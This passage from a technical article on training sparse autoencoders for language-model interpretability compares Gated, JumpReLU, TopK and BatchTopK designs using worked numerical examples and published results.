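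The other parts of the design matter less. Fully separate encoder matrices performed slightly worse than tied ones, despite their greater flexibility. Removing the scale factor $e^{r_i}$, so that the two paths differed only in bias, also made performance slightly worse.

In the example from the previous section, the activation has magnitudes 3, 1 and 0.4 along three orthogonal dictionary directions, and $\lambda = 1$. For the gate, the penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction error add up to the ordinary L1 loss, so its pre-activations settle at 2.5, 0.5 and −0.1. The first two latents are therefore active and the third is not. Only the reconstruction error trains the magnitude path, so it outputs the true values of 3 and 1. The squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.66 for the L1-trained code. The Gated SAE still uses soft thresholding, but only to decide which latents are active.

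### The Gated SAE against L1 baselines

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on three language models. In the single-layer GELU-1L, they used the neuron activations of the MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer. In Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, they used MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma. The L1-trained baselines were 50% wider.

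Several pairs of SAEs in the result tables have almost the same loss recovered, so it is easy to compare how many latents each one used.

| Activations | L1 baseline: L0 | Loss recovered | Gated SAE: L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output, layer 16 | 79.8 | 78.44% | 38.3 | 78.41% |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 4 | 62.1 | 90.96% | 24.7 | 90.94% |
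| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 6 | 25.4 | 97.90% | 4.3 | 97.83% |

In the top three rows, the Gated SAE needed 40% to 48% as many active latents as the baseline, consistent with the paper's summary that Gated SAEs need about half as many. The baselines' disadvantage is a training artifact in the sense defined earlier, because they were wider and had more active latents, which rules out budget error.

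The sixfold difference at layer 6 of Gemma-7B is less reliable. Only 39% of that baseline's latents ever fired, compared with 98% of the Gated SAE's, so much of the difference may come from a poor training run. The layer 20 comparison does not have this problem, because 88% of the baseline's 196,608 latents fired, which is far more than the Gated SAE's entire dictionary of 131,072.

The paper reports that Gated SAEs did better than the baseline at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. At some attention sites in Gemma-7B, the two designs were close. At layer 20, for instance, a baseline with an L0 of 149 recovered 95.0% of the loss, and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 178 recovered 94.7%. That comparison is not very informative, because replacing this attention output with zeros raises the model's loss by only 0.03.

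Gated SAEs had a relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ close to 1 on Pythia-2.8B too, where all the values in the paper's tables were between 0.985 and 1.012. Baselines on the same model's attention outputs had values between 0.75 and 0.93, except in one run where almost no latents fired. A few Gated SAEs trained on Gemma-7B with very weak penalties had $\gamma$ well above 1, in one case 2.56, so their reconstructions were much too large. Some weakly penalised baselines had the same problem, so gating is probably not the cause.

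A lower error would be less useful if the latents had become harder to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, without telling them which design it came from. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This result is too weak to establish an improvement, but it makes a substantial loss of interpretability unlikely.

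### The gate as a threshold

With tied weights, the gate and magnitude paths reduce to a single encoder with an unusual activation function. The gate for latent $i$ opens when

$$w_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate},i} > 0$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. Multiplying both sides by the positive number $e^{r_i}$ and then adding $b_{\text{mag},i}$ turns the left-hand side into the magnitude pre-activation plus a constant. Moving the constant to the right gives

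$$\pi^{\text{mag}}_i > \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\,b_{\text{gate},i}$$

So the gate compares the magnitude pre-activation with a fixed threshold, one for each latent. If the pre-activation exceeds the threshold, the latent takes its full value, and otherwise it is zero. For positive $\theta$ this function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

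It is also the function required for the invented feature, since it cuts off at $\theta$ but measures magnitudes from 0. In the example with three magnitudes, the scale factor is 1, the magnitude bias is 0 and the gate bias is −0.5, so the threshold is 0.5.

The equivalence holds for a finished SAE but does not determine how to train one. An SAE built in the JumpReLU form does not need a gate, an auxiliary reconstruction or an L1 penalty if its thresholds can be learned another way.

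### Training a threshold with an L0 penalty

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero latents. This is the quantity that L1 stands in for, and it does not depend on how large the latents are.

Gradient descent cannot learn the threshold directly, because on any single input the derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. If a latent's pre-activation is 0.8 and its threshold is 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.51 leaves the latent on with a value of 0.8, so the loss does not change. The loss stays constant until the threshold reaches 0.8, where the latent turns off and the loss jumps.

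The average loss over many inputs behaves differently. Pre-activations vary from one input to the next, so wherever the threshold lies, raising it slightly turns the latent off on the small share of inputs whose pre-activations were just above it. That share changes smoothly, and so does the average loss. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\;\big|\;\pi_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\;p_i(\theta_i)$$

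where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder column and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold. By convention, $\hat{x}$ includes a latent that sits exactly at its threshold at half its value. The expectation is then the average amount of squared error that turning the latent off would add on inputs at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the amount of penalty it would save. When the saving is larger, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. The density is there because a threshold matters more in a region where many pre-activations lie.

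Nobody knows this density in advance, so training has to estimate it from each batch of inputs. A standard statistical method for this is kernel density estimation. In its simplest form, one counts the samples in a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the point of interest and divides by $\varepsilon$ times the total number of samples. If 20 out of 1,000 samples fall in a window of width 0.1, the estimated density is 0.2. Applied to a batch of $N$ inputs, the same method gives an estimate of the whole derivative:

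$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x_n - \hat{x}_n) - \lambda\Big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_n)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $K$ is 1 when its argument lies within half a unit of zero, and 0 otherwise.

In practice, the training code uses a straight-through estimator instead of computing this sum separately. The forward pass applies the real step function, and the backward pass replaces its true slope, which is zero, with an invented one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the step in the L0 penalty a slope of $-1/\varepsilon$ with respect to the threshold, and the JumpReLU a slope of $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$, whenever the pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. They proved that with these slopes, the gradient that ordinary backpropagation averages over a batch is exactly the kernel density estimate above, so the average approximates a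 true gradient even though the invented slopes are wrong for each single input.

The width $\varepsilon$ is called the bandwidth. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few inputs, while a wide one biases the estimate by including inputs far from the threshold, where turning the latent off affects the error differently. After trying several values, Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Replacing the rectangular window with a triangular or Gaussian one made little difference.

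A bandwidth of 0.001 seems to leave very little training signal for each latent's threshold. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 70, an average latent is on for only about 2 of the 4,096 inputs in a batch, and a pre-activation contributes to the threshold's gradient only if it falls within 0.0005 of the threshold. Most batches therefore probably provide no gradient for a typical threshold. Rajamanoharan wrote in an online discussion of the method that a given bandwidth can be too wide in some cases, and that adjusting it during training would require a reliable method.

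### Hard thresholding

If the dictionary directions are orthonormal, meaning that they are at right angles and have length one, the L0 loss has a simple solution. Take one direction along which the activation has magnitude $a$. If its latent is on with value $f$, its share of the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda$. The penalty is the same whatever $f$ is, so the best value is $f = a$ and the cost is $\lambda$. If the latent is off, the cost is the missing squared magnitude, $a^2$. Keeping the latent is therefore worthwhile only when $a^2 > \lambda$:

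$$f = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a > \sqrt{\lambda}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This operation is called hard thresholding. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the threshold $\theta$ leads to the same threshold. With orthonormal directions, turning off a latent at its threshold adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error and removes $\lambda$ from the penalty, so the derivative is $(\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta)$. It is negative below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and positive above it, so gradient descent moves the threshold to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ from either side.

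With $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.71, so magnitudes of 3, 1 and 0.4 give a code of 3, 1 and 0. The squared error is 0.16 and the penalty is 1, for a total loss of 1.16. The total would be higher if the autoencoder kept all three latents (1.5, with no error and a penalty of 1.5) or only the strongest (1.66, with an error of 1.16 and a penalty of 0.5).

| Training | Latent is on when | Value when on | Code for 3, 1, 0.4 | Squared error |
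|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 1$ | $a > \lambda/2 = 0.5$ | $a - \lambda/2$ | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.66 |
| Gated, $\lambda = 1$ | $a > \lambda/2 = 0.5$ | $a$ | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 |
| JumpReLU with L0, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $a > \sqrt{\lambda} \approx 0.71$ | $a$ | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 |

The coefficients in the table are not on a common scale, because L1 multiplies $\lambda$ by a magnitude and L0 multiplies it by a count. The important difference is that the value of an active latent depends on $\lambda$ under L1 but not under the other two designs.

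### Weak activations and interference

Hard thresholding either keeps a magnitude unchanged or sets it to zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a JumpReLU SAE would reproduce a magnitude of 0.71 exactly but set a magnitude of 0.70 to zero, leaving a squared error of 0.49. Omitting a single feature can add no more than $\lambda$ to the error, but omissions add up. Omitting ten features of magnitude 0.4 leaves an error of 1.6, compared with 1 for omitting one feature of magnitude 1.

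With orthonormal directions, this error is budget error. A single threshold keeps the strongest activations across all inputs. Any other code with the same average L0 would have to drop a stronger activation to keep a weaker one, so a better training method could not reduce the error.

In real dictionaries the directions overlap, so the pre-activation is only a noisy measurement of the true magnitude. In the invented example from the start of this section, a cutoff at 1 misses the feature on about 2% of the inputs where it is on and fires on 16% of those where it is off. Raising the cutoff reduces false activations but misses the feature more often. A weak activation and interference can produce the same pre-activation, and no threshold can then separate them. An encoder that took the other active latents into account might be able to, so training might still reduce this part of the error.

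The jump also makes the reconstruction change abruptly, by $\theta_i$ along the latent's decoder direction, when a pre-activation crosses its threshold. The language model's own MLPs and attention heads have no such steps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned in their Gated SAE paper that the abrupt change causes problems for integrated gradients, a method that attributes a model's output to its parts by adding up small changes along a path.

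### Reaching a chosen L0

The coefficient $\lambda$ determines how much a latent must reduce the squared error to be worth using. The number of latents that meet that standard also depends on the activations and the dictionary. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still describe a JumpReLU SAE's sparsity as something designers tune through the penalty coefficient. The resulting L0 values can be some way off a round number. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (June 2026) compares JumpReLU SAEs in groups of similar sparsity and lists L0 values of 155, 150 and 125 for the three widths in its group at about 160.

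One solution is to penalise the distance between L0 and a target. *Jumping Ahead* introduced such a penalty, proportional to $(\|z\|_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and the same straight-through estimator can train SAEs with it. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained with this penalty had an L0 close to the target and a frontier similar to that of SAEs trained with the plain L0 penalty.

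The quadratic penalty has since become the main sparsity term in the largest open collection of JumpReLU SAEs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December. Their loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\,\big(\|z\|_0 - L_0^{*}\big)^2$$

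with targets $L_0^{*}$ between 10 and 150. The pressure on a threshold is now proportional to the relative distance from the target. It vanishes when the SAE reaches the target and reverses if L0 falls too low. The bandwidth is still 0.001, but $\lambda$ rises from zero over the first 50,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the original recipe.

Taken literally, a quadratic penalty on each input penalizes variation in L0 across inputs as well as an average that misses the target. This is because the mean squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the average L0 from the target plus the variance of L0. With a target of 50, an SAE that used 20 latents on half of its inputs and 80 on the rest would be penalized despite averaging exactly 50. The penalty therefore pushes every token towards the same number of latents, a drawback that TopK shares. Averaging L0 over a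 batch before taking its squared distance from the target would avoid the problem. The similar frontiers in *Jumping Ahead* suggest that any harm was small in that experiment.

Being able to choose L0 also makes it easy to change L0 and dictionary width at the same time. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used the quadratic penalty for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. A drop in error across these SAEs can't be attributed to width alone.

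### Sparsity pressure on the other weights

In the original JumpReLU recipe, the L0 penalty has a gradient only with respect to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error. One benefit is that the penalty cannot tilt the decoder's columns towards each other, as L1 can. But nothing discourages the encoder from producing pre-activations that exceed their thresholds on a large share of inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought this was not necessarily a problem, because the thresholds control sparsity.

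However, JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 78 latents out of 131,072. Because they fire so often, 78 of them would account for at least about 8 of the active latents on an average token. All the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100.

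A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that methods that reduce shrinkage often produce latents that activate very frequently. It found these latents pathological at high L0, but SAEs with a low L0 had latents at least comparable in quality to those of standard SAEs.

A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0, so training can penalise it directly using the straight-through estimator. McDougall and colleagues added a secondary penalty of this kind to the quadratic one in *Gemma Scope 2*. This may increase reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already suggested that suppressing frequent latents might move the JumpReLU frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs, which might be close to the best that SAEs can do without such latents. If so, some of the original JumpReLU's low error depends on these unwanted latents.

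Anthropic changed the recipe in a different way in January 2025. Its SAEs use a JumpReLU and a straight-through estimator, but the gradient reaches all the parameters instead of only the thresholds. A smoother function replaces the L0 count:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4\,|z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. A latent that contributes 0.1 to the reconstruction receives 38% of the full penalty, one that contributes 0.5 receives 96%, and beyond 1 the penalty is nearly constant. The penalty therefore behaves like L1 for very weak latents and like L0 for the rest.

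The penalty's slope should cause hardly any shrinkage at Anthropic's settings. The suggested value of $\lambda_S$ is 20, for activations with an average length of $\sqrt{n}$. With orthonormal directions, a latent would be worth keeping only if its magnitude exceeded $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, where the curve is almost perfectly flat. The slope probably has its main effect early in training. Anthropic sets the encoder's biases so that around 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, and then raises $\lambda_S$ from zero over the whole run. While many latents are still weak, the penalty can change the encoder weights directly, without the thresholds having to move first.

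Anthropic also uses a much wider bandwidth, $\varepsilon = 2$. This is not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's 0.001 because the two groups scale their activations differently. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, it corresponds to about 0.03 on Google DeepMind's scale, which is about 30 times the original width. The wider bandwidth lets many more inputs contribute to each update, but risks more bias. Anthropic also adds a very small penalty on latents that stay off, which gives them a gradient, and found this extremely helpful in reducing the number of dead latents.

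Anthropic published no benchmarks with this recipe and said it had not extensively tested the individual choices. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* gives an independent account by a researcher who added the method to SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. It reports that the original recipe needed about 2 billion tokens of training, and that for the first billion or so, L0 hardly fell and raising the coefficient seemed to have no effect. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient and training took far fewer tokens. Anthropic's version also worked on synthetic data with known features, where the researcher had never got the original to work. On that data, its L0 tended to settle at the true number of active features over a range of coefficients, though less consistently than with L1.

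The original recipe's slow start is consistent with its narrow bandwidth, but Anthropic changed the penalty, bandwidth, gradient and initialisation together, so any of these changes could have caused the improvement. The post reports one practitioner's experience of how easily the SAEs train and how well their latents work as classifiers, but it does not compare the two recipes' reconstruction error at equal L0.

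## What changes when the number of active latents is set directly?

A penalty coefficient sets L0 only indirectly. Gao and colleagues put the number of active latents into the activation function instead, using the k-sparse autoencoder that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

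TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at their full values and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity term because at most $k$ latents can be active, whatever the weights are.

Without a sparsity penalty, the loss does not shrink the values of the active latents. With $k = 2$, TopK encodes the activation with magnitudes 3, 1 and 0.4 along orthonormal directions as 3, 1 and 0, the same code that the Gated and JumpReLU designs produce. TopK also removes the incentive to use very weak latents, since each active latent takes up one of the $k$ places.

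TopK behaves like a JumpReLU whose threshold is set for each token so that exactly $k$ pre-activations exceed it. This threshold is not learned, so training needs no straight-through estimator. The decoder columns no longer need unit length, since there is no sparsity penalty that longer columns could lower by allowing smaller activations. Gao and colleagues kept them at unit length anyway because it slightly lowered the error. One plausible reason is that TopK ranks latents by value, which matches the size of their contributions to the reconstruction only when the columns have equal length.

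### Dead latents

A latent outside the top $k$ on a given token receives no gradient from that token. If it is outside the top $k$ on every token, it never changes. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. In their tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents, up to 90% died without countermeasures.

Dead latents raise the reconstruction error by making the dictionary smaller than its nominal width. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gives a rough estimate of the increase. At $k = 32$, it predicts a normalised error of about 0.34 with 2.1 million latents and about 0.40 with a tenth as many. The extra error is a training artifact, since better training removes it at the same width and L0, but it resembles budget error because directions are missing from the dictionary.

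Gao and colleagues used two countermeasures. The simpler one is tied initialisation, which starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and then lets them diverge during training. Each latent therefore starts out responding to the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, so it is useful from the first step. Tied initialisation also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

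The other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. At each step, the training code computes the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) and decodes them into an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that residual. The full loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

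with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The dead latents thus learn directions that would reduce the error, until their pre-activations are large enough to win places in the top $k$. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training. With both countermeasures, only 7% of latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents.

The same recipe can fail badly on other kinds of network. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They traced the difference to the average activation $\mu$. At the start of training, when the biases are zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

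$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input, so it determines which latents fire if $\mu$ is very long compared with the variation around it. A latent pointing away from $\mu$ then has a negative pre-activation on every input, which is set to zero by the ReLU that TopK SAEs usually apply before selection. A latent pointing only slightly towards $\mu$ passes the ReLU but is never selected, because the $k$ latents that point most closely towards $\mu$ always have larger pre-activations.

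Writing $R$ for the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents that are dead at initialisation:

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{R}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{R}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, $t_k$ is the value above which a fraction $k/n$ of a standard normal distribution lies. With 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ and $R = 10$, about a third of the latents are always negative and 98% never reach the top $k$. Across 454 model-layer combinations, the rank correlation between $R$ and the measured death rate was 0.82 for latents that are always negative and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$.

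AuxK speeds up the recovery of latents that are sometimes positive but miss the top k. It doesn't do so for latents that are always negative, presumably because the ReLU blocks their gradient in the auxiliary loss too. These always-negative latents recover only as the decoder bias slowly learns the mean activation. Subtracting the mean before training fixes this immediately. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of dead latents at initialisation from 98% to under 5% without an auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues initialised their decoder bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which should have a similar effect.

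Simon and colleagues trained an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tested. Dead latents therefore need not contribute much to the residual of a carefully trained language-model SAE, though they may still do so in very wide dictionaries.

### Sharing the budget across tokens

Gao and colleagues would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token. The BatchTopK method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by pooling all the pre-activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and keeping the $nk$ largest. Tokens still use $k$ latents on average, but a single token may use more or fewer. Training is otherwise the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary loss.

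Take a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$ and orthonormal directions. Token A has magnitudes 3, 1 and 0.4, and token B has 2, 1.8 and 1.5.

| | Code for A | Error on A | Code for B | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 2, 1.8, 0 | 2.25 | 2.41 |
| BatchTopK | 3, 0, 0 | 1.16 | 2, 1.8, 1.5 | 0 | 1.16 |

TopK keeps the magnitude of 1 in token A and drops the 1.5 in token B. Dropping the 1 and keeping the 1.5 instead, as BatchTopK does, adds 1 to the error on A and removes 2.25 from the error on B. No other code with four active latents has a lower error, because with orthonormal directions the error is the sum of the squares of the dropped magnitudes, and BatchTopK drops the smallest ones. Both designs use two latents per token on average, so by that count the difference of 1.25 between them is a training artifact.

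BatchTopK allocates latents by activation magnitude, which is not the same as a token's complexity. If token B had the same features at half the strength, its magnitudes would be 1, 0.9 and 0.75. The four largest values in the batch would then be 3, 1, 1 and 0.9, so each token would get two latents, and B would lose its third even though its mix of features had not changed. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls this competition an "activation lottery", in which features with rare but extreme values crowd out those that fire steadily at moderate strength. This criticism has little force if the goal is to minimise squared error, because dropping a large value adds more error than dropping a small one. It matters more if moderate activations carry information that squared error underweights.

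### A fixed threshold for inference

Under BatchTopK, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch. Token A gets one active latent when batched with token B but two when batched with a copy of itself, because the four largest values are then 3, 3, 1 and 1. This would be awkward in use, since the same activation could have a different explanation in different batches.

Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace BatchTopK with a JumpReLU after training. They record the smallest value that BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches and use the average as a single threshold for all latents. In the example, the smallest value kept is 1.5 when A is paired with B and 1 when A is paired with its copy, so the threshold is 1.25. Token A then always has the code 3, 0, 0, and token B always keeps all three latents. This is still the usual procedure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*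 (2026) describes BatchTopK with a global threshold at inference, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates the threshold from statistics collected during training.

A trained BatchTopK SAE has the same form as a JumpReLU SAE trained with an L0 penalty, except that all its latents share one threshold. If the decoder columns have fixed length, a latent with more interference than others can get a higher effective cutoff only through a lower encoder bias, which also lowers its value when it fires. BatchTopK thus allows L0 to be chosen directly, but it can't adjust a latent's cutoff separately from its activation values.

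The threshold fixes L0 only approximately. The two example batches contain three tokens like A and one like B, so a threshold of 1.25 gives an average of 1.5 latents instead of 2. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, which makes the cutoff much steadier, but L0 can still miss its target. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) measured an L0 of 302 for a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 320 on Gemma 2 2B. On image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, a target of 140 gave an L0 of 153.

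This drift can distort comparisons. In the CLIP experiment, the BatchTopK SAE explained 94.3% of the variance and the TopK SAE with the same nominal $k$ explained 93.3%, but the BatchTopK SAE used 13 more latents per input. Interpolating between the TopK results at 140 and 180 latents suggests that TopK would have explained about 94.0% with 153, so most of BatchTopK's apparent advantage came from its higher L0.

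### How much a flexible budget gains

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in trained BatchTopK SAEs ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. The inputs with the fewest active latents were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. A TopK SAE would still use all $k$ latents on it. On both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 had lower reconstruction error than TopK SAEs and degraded the language model's predictions less.

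However, the gain can be very small. Stępień and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with their own design, SoftSAE. The table shows the share of variance each left unexplained, with the measured L0 in brackets.

| Target $k$ | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.2% (20) | 16.9% (19.5) | 17.9% (18.0) |
| 40 | 14.3% (40) | 14.3% (38.3) | 15.4% (36.7) |
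| 80 | 11.8% (80) | 11.8% (75.6) | 12.6% (74.4) |
| 160 | 9.6% (160) | 9.6% (150.6) | 10.9% (152.7) |
| 320 | 7.3% (320) | 7.2% (302.3) | 8.0% (302.4) |

At targets of 40 and above, BatchTopK left about the same error as TopK while using 4% to 6% fewer latents. It halved the error in the two-token example, but there one token needed a single latent and the other needed three. Gemma 2 2B's activations seem to contain much less of this imbalance, or else it falls on features too weak to affect the squared error.

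SoftSAE uses a small network to predict from each activation how many latents, $k$, it needs. Choosing the top $k$ is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth version that multiplies every latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the predicted $k$. A penalty applies when the average prediction approaches or exceeds the budget. Near the end of training, an ordinary TopK with the predicted $k$ replaces the smooth version, because otherwise latents with tiny weights could carry information while hardly counting against the budget.

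The predictions look sensible, with few latents for pictures of a single object on a plain background and many for pictures with several objects or with text. But the table shows no benefit for reconstruction. At a target of 160, SoftSAE's error was about 14% higher than BatchTopK's, despite a slightly higher L0. It also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the other designs. Stępień and colleagues argue for SoftSAE mainly on the quality of the latents.

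The two-token example suggests why predicting $k$ is unlikely to reduce error. With orthonormal directions, a single cutoff for all tokens already gives the lowest total error for a given average L0, so a perfect prediction of $k$ could only match it. A predictor could do better only by exploiting overlap between directions, for instance by recognising inputs on which several large pre-activations are redundant.

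Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) report a much more favourable result in *AdaptiveK*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from an activation. The prediction then sets $k$ to a value between 20 and 320. On eight language models, their SAEs had lower error at equal sparsity than seven other designs, including TopK and BatchTopK.

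That result needs to be confirmed with a normal amount of training data. Yao and colleagues trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 texts, whereas the SAEs in *SAEBench* were trained on 500 million tokens. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, an average latent would fire about 1,200 times in the first case and about 2.4 million times in the second. With so little data, a lower error may mainly reflect faster learning. The AdaptiveK loss also includes a small L1 penalty, so it differs from TopK in more than the choice of $k$.

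### Changing $k$ after training

Because TopK has no parameters of its own, one can replace the $k$ used in training with another value, $k'$, without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues did this to test whether the reconstruction improves steadily as latents are added from strongest to weakest.

When a sparse autoencoder trained with $k$ active latents is run with a different number, $k'$, its reconstructions improve as $k'$ increases up to $k$ and slightly beyond it. For larger $k'$ the error becomes substantially worse, though the effect on the language model's loss is milder. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

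Overlapping directions can produce this effect. Suppose an activation is $2d_1$ and the dictionary also contains a direction $d_2$ whose cosine with $d_1$ is 0.6. If the encoder rows match the decoder columns, the pre-activations are 2 and 1.2. The reconstruction is perfect with $k = 1$, but using $k' = 2$ adds an unwanted $1.2\,d_2$, which gives a squared error of 1.44. Training at $k = 1$ would never have corrected the 1.2 on this input, because that value never reached the output.

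Gao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a second reconstruction error at a larger $k$ to the training loss, a method they call Multi-TopK. Using $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$ was enough to make reconstruction improve over the whole range of $k'$. For example, an SAE trained at $k = 32$ would also learn to reconstruct each activation with 128 latents, with that second error given an eighth of the weight. The error at $k$ itself rose slightly.

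Later work extends the idea to many values of $k$ at once. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains with $k$ set to powers of two up to a chosen maximum, and its SAE can run with any $k$ or with a plain ReLU. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) averages the error over every $k$ from 1 to 128. On Gemma 2 2B, this single SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. Averaging over every eighth value worked equally well. So training for several values of $k$ need not raise the error, at least when the extra values are smaller than the largest one needed.

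Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training has a similar effect, because some tokens then get more than $k$ latents. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold and TopK gave the same error when the average L0 was below the $k$ used in training, but the threshold was worse above it. Balagansky and colleagues switched a TopK SAE to a threshold at an L0 of 64, which lowered its explained variance from 85.77% to 85.11% and raised its error by about 5%. The same switch raised the explained variance of a BatchTopK SAE, whose training had already varied the number of latents per token, by 0.13 percentage points. BatchTopK SAEs trained with an average of 128 latents per token also continued to improve when given up to 512.

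The curves match below the training $k$, so a threshold did not lower the error there, even though it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. This is further evidence that such flexibility helps little. Gao and colleagues had rescaled every activation to the same length, which removes one reason for tokens to need different numbers of latents, so the result may not carry over to activations in their original scale.

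Reducing $k$ after training causes a different problem, which is that many latents almost stop firing. When Balagansky and colleagues cut TopK and BatchTopK SAEs from 128 active latents to 32, many more latents fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. These latents had mostly been among the weaker ones on the inputs where they fired, so they were rarely selected after the cut. An SAE trained at 32 would have used more of its dictionary.

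### Where the L1 penalty does its damage

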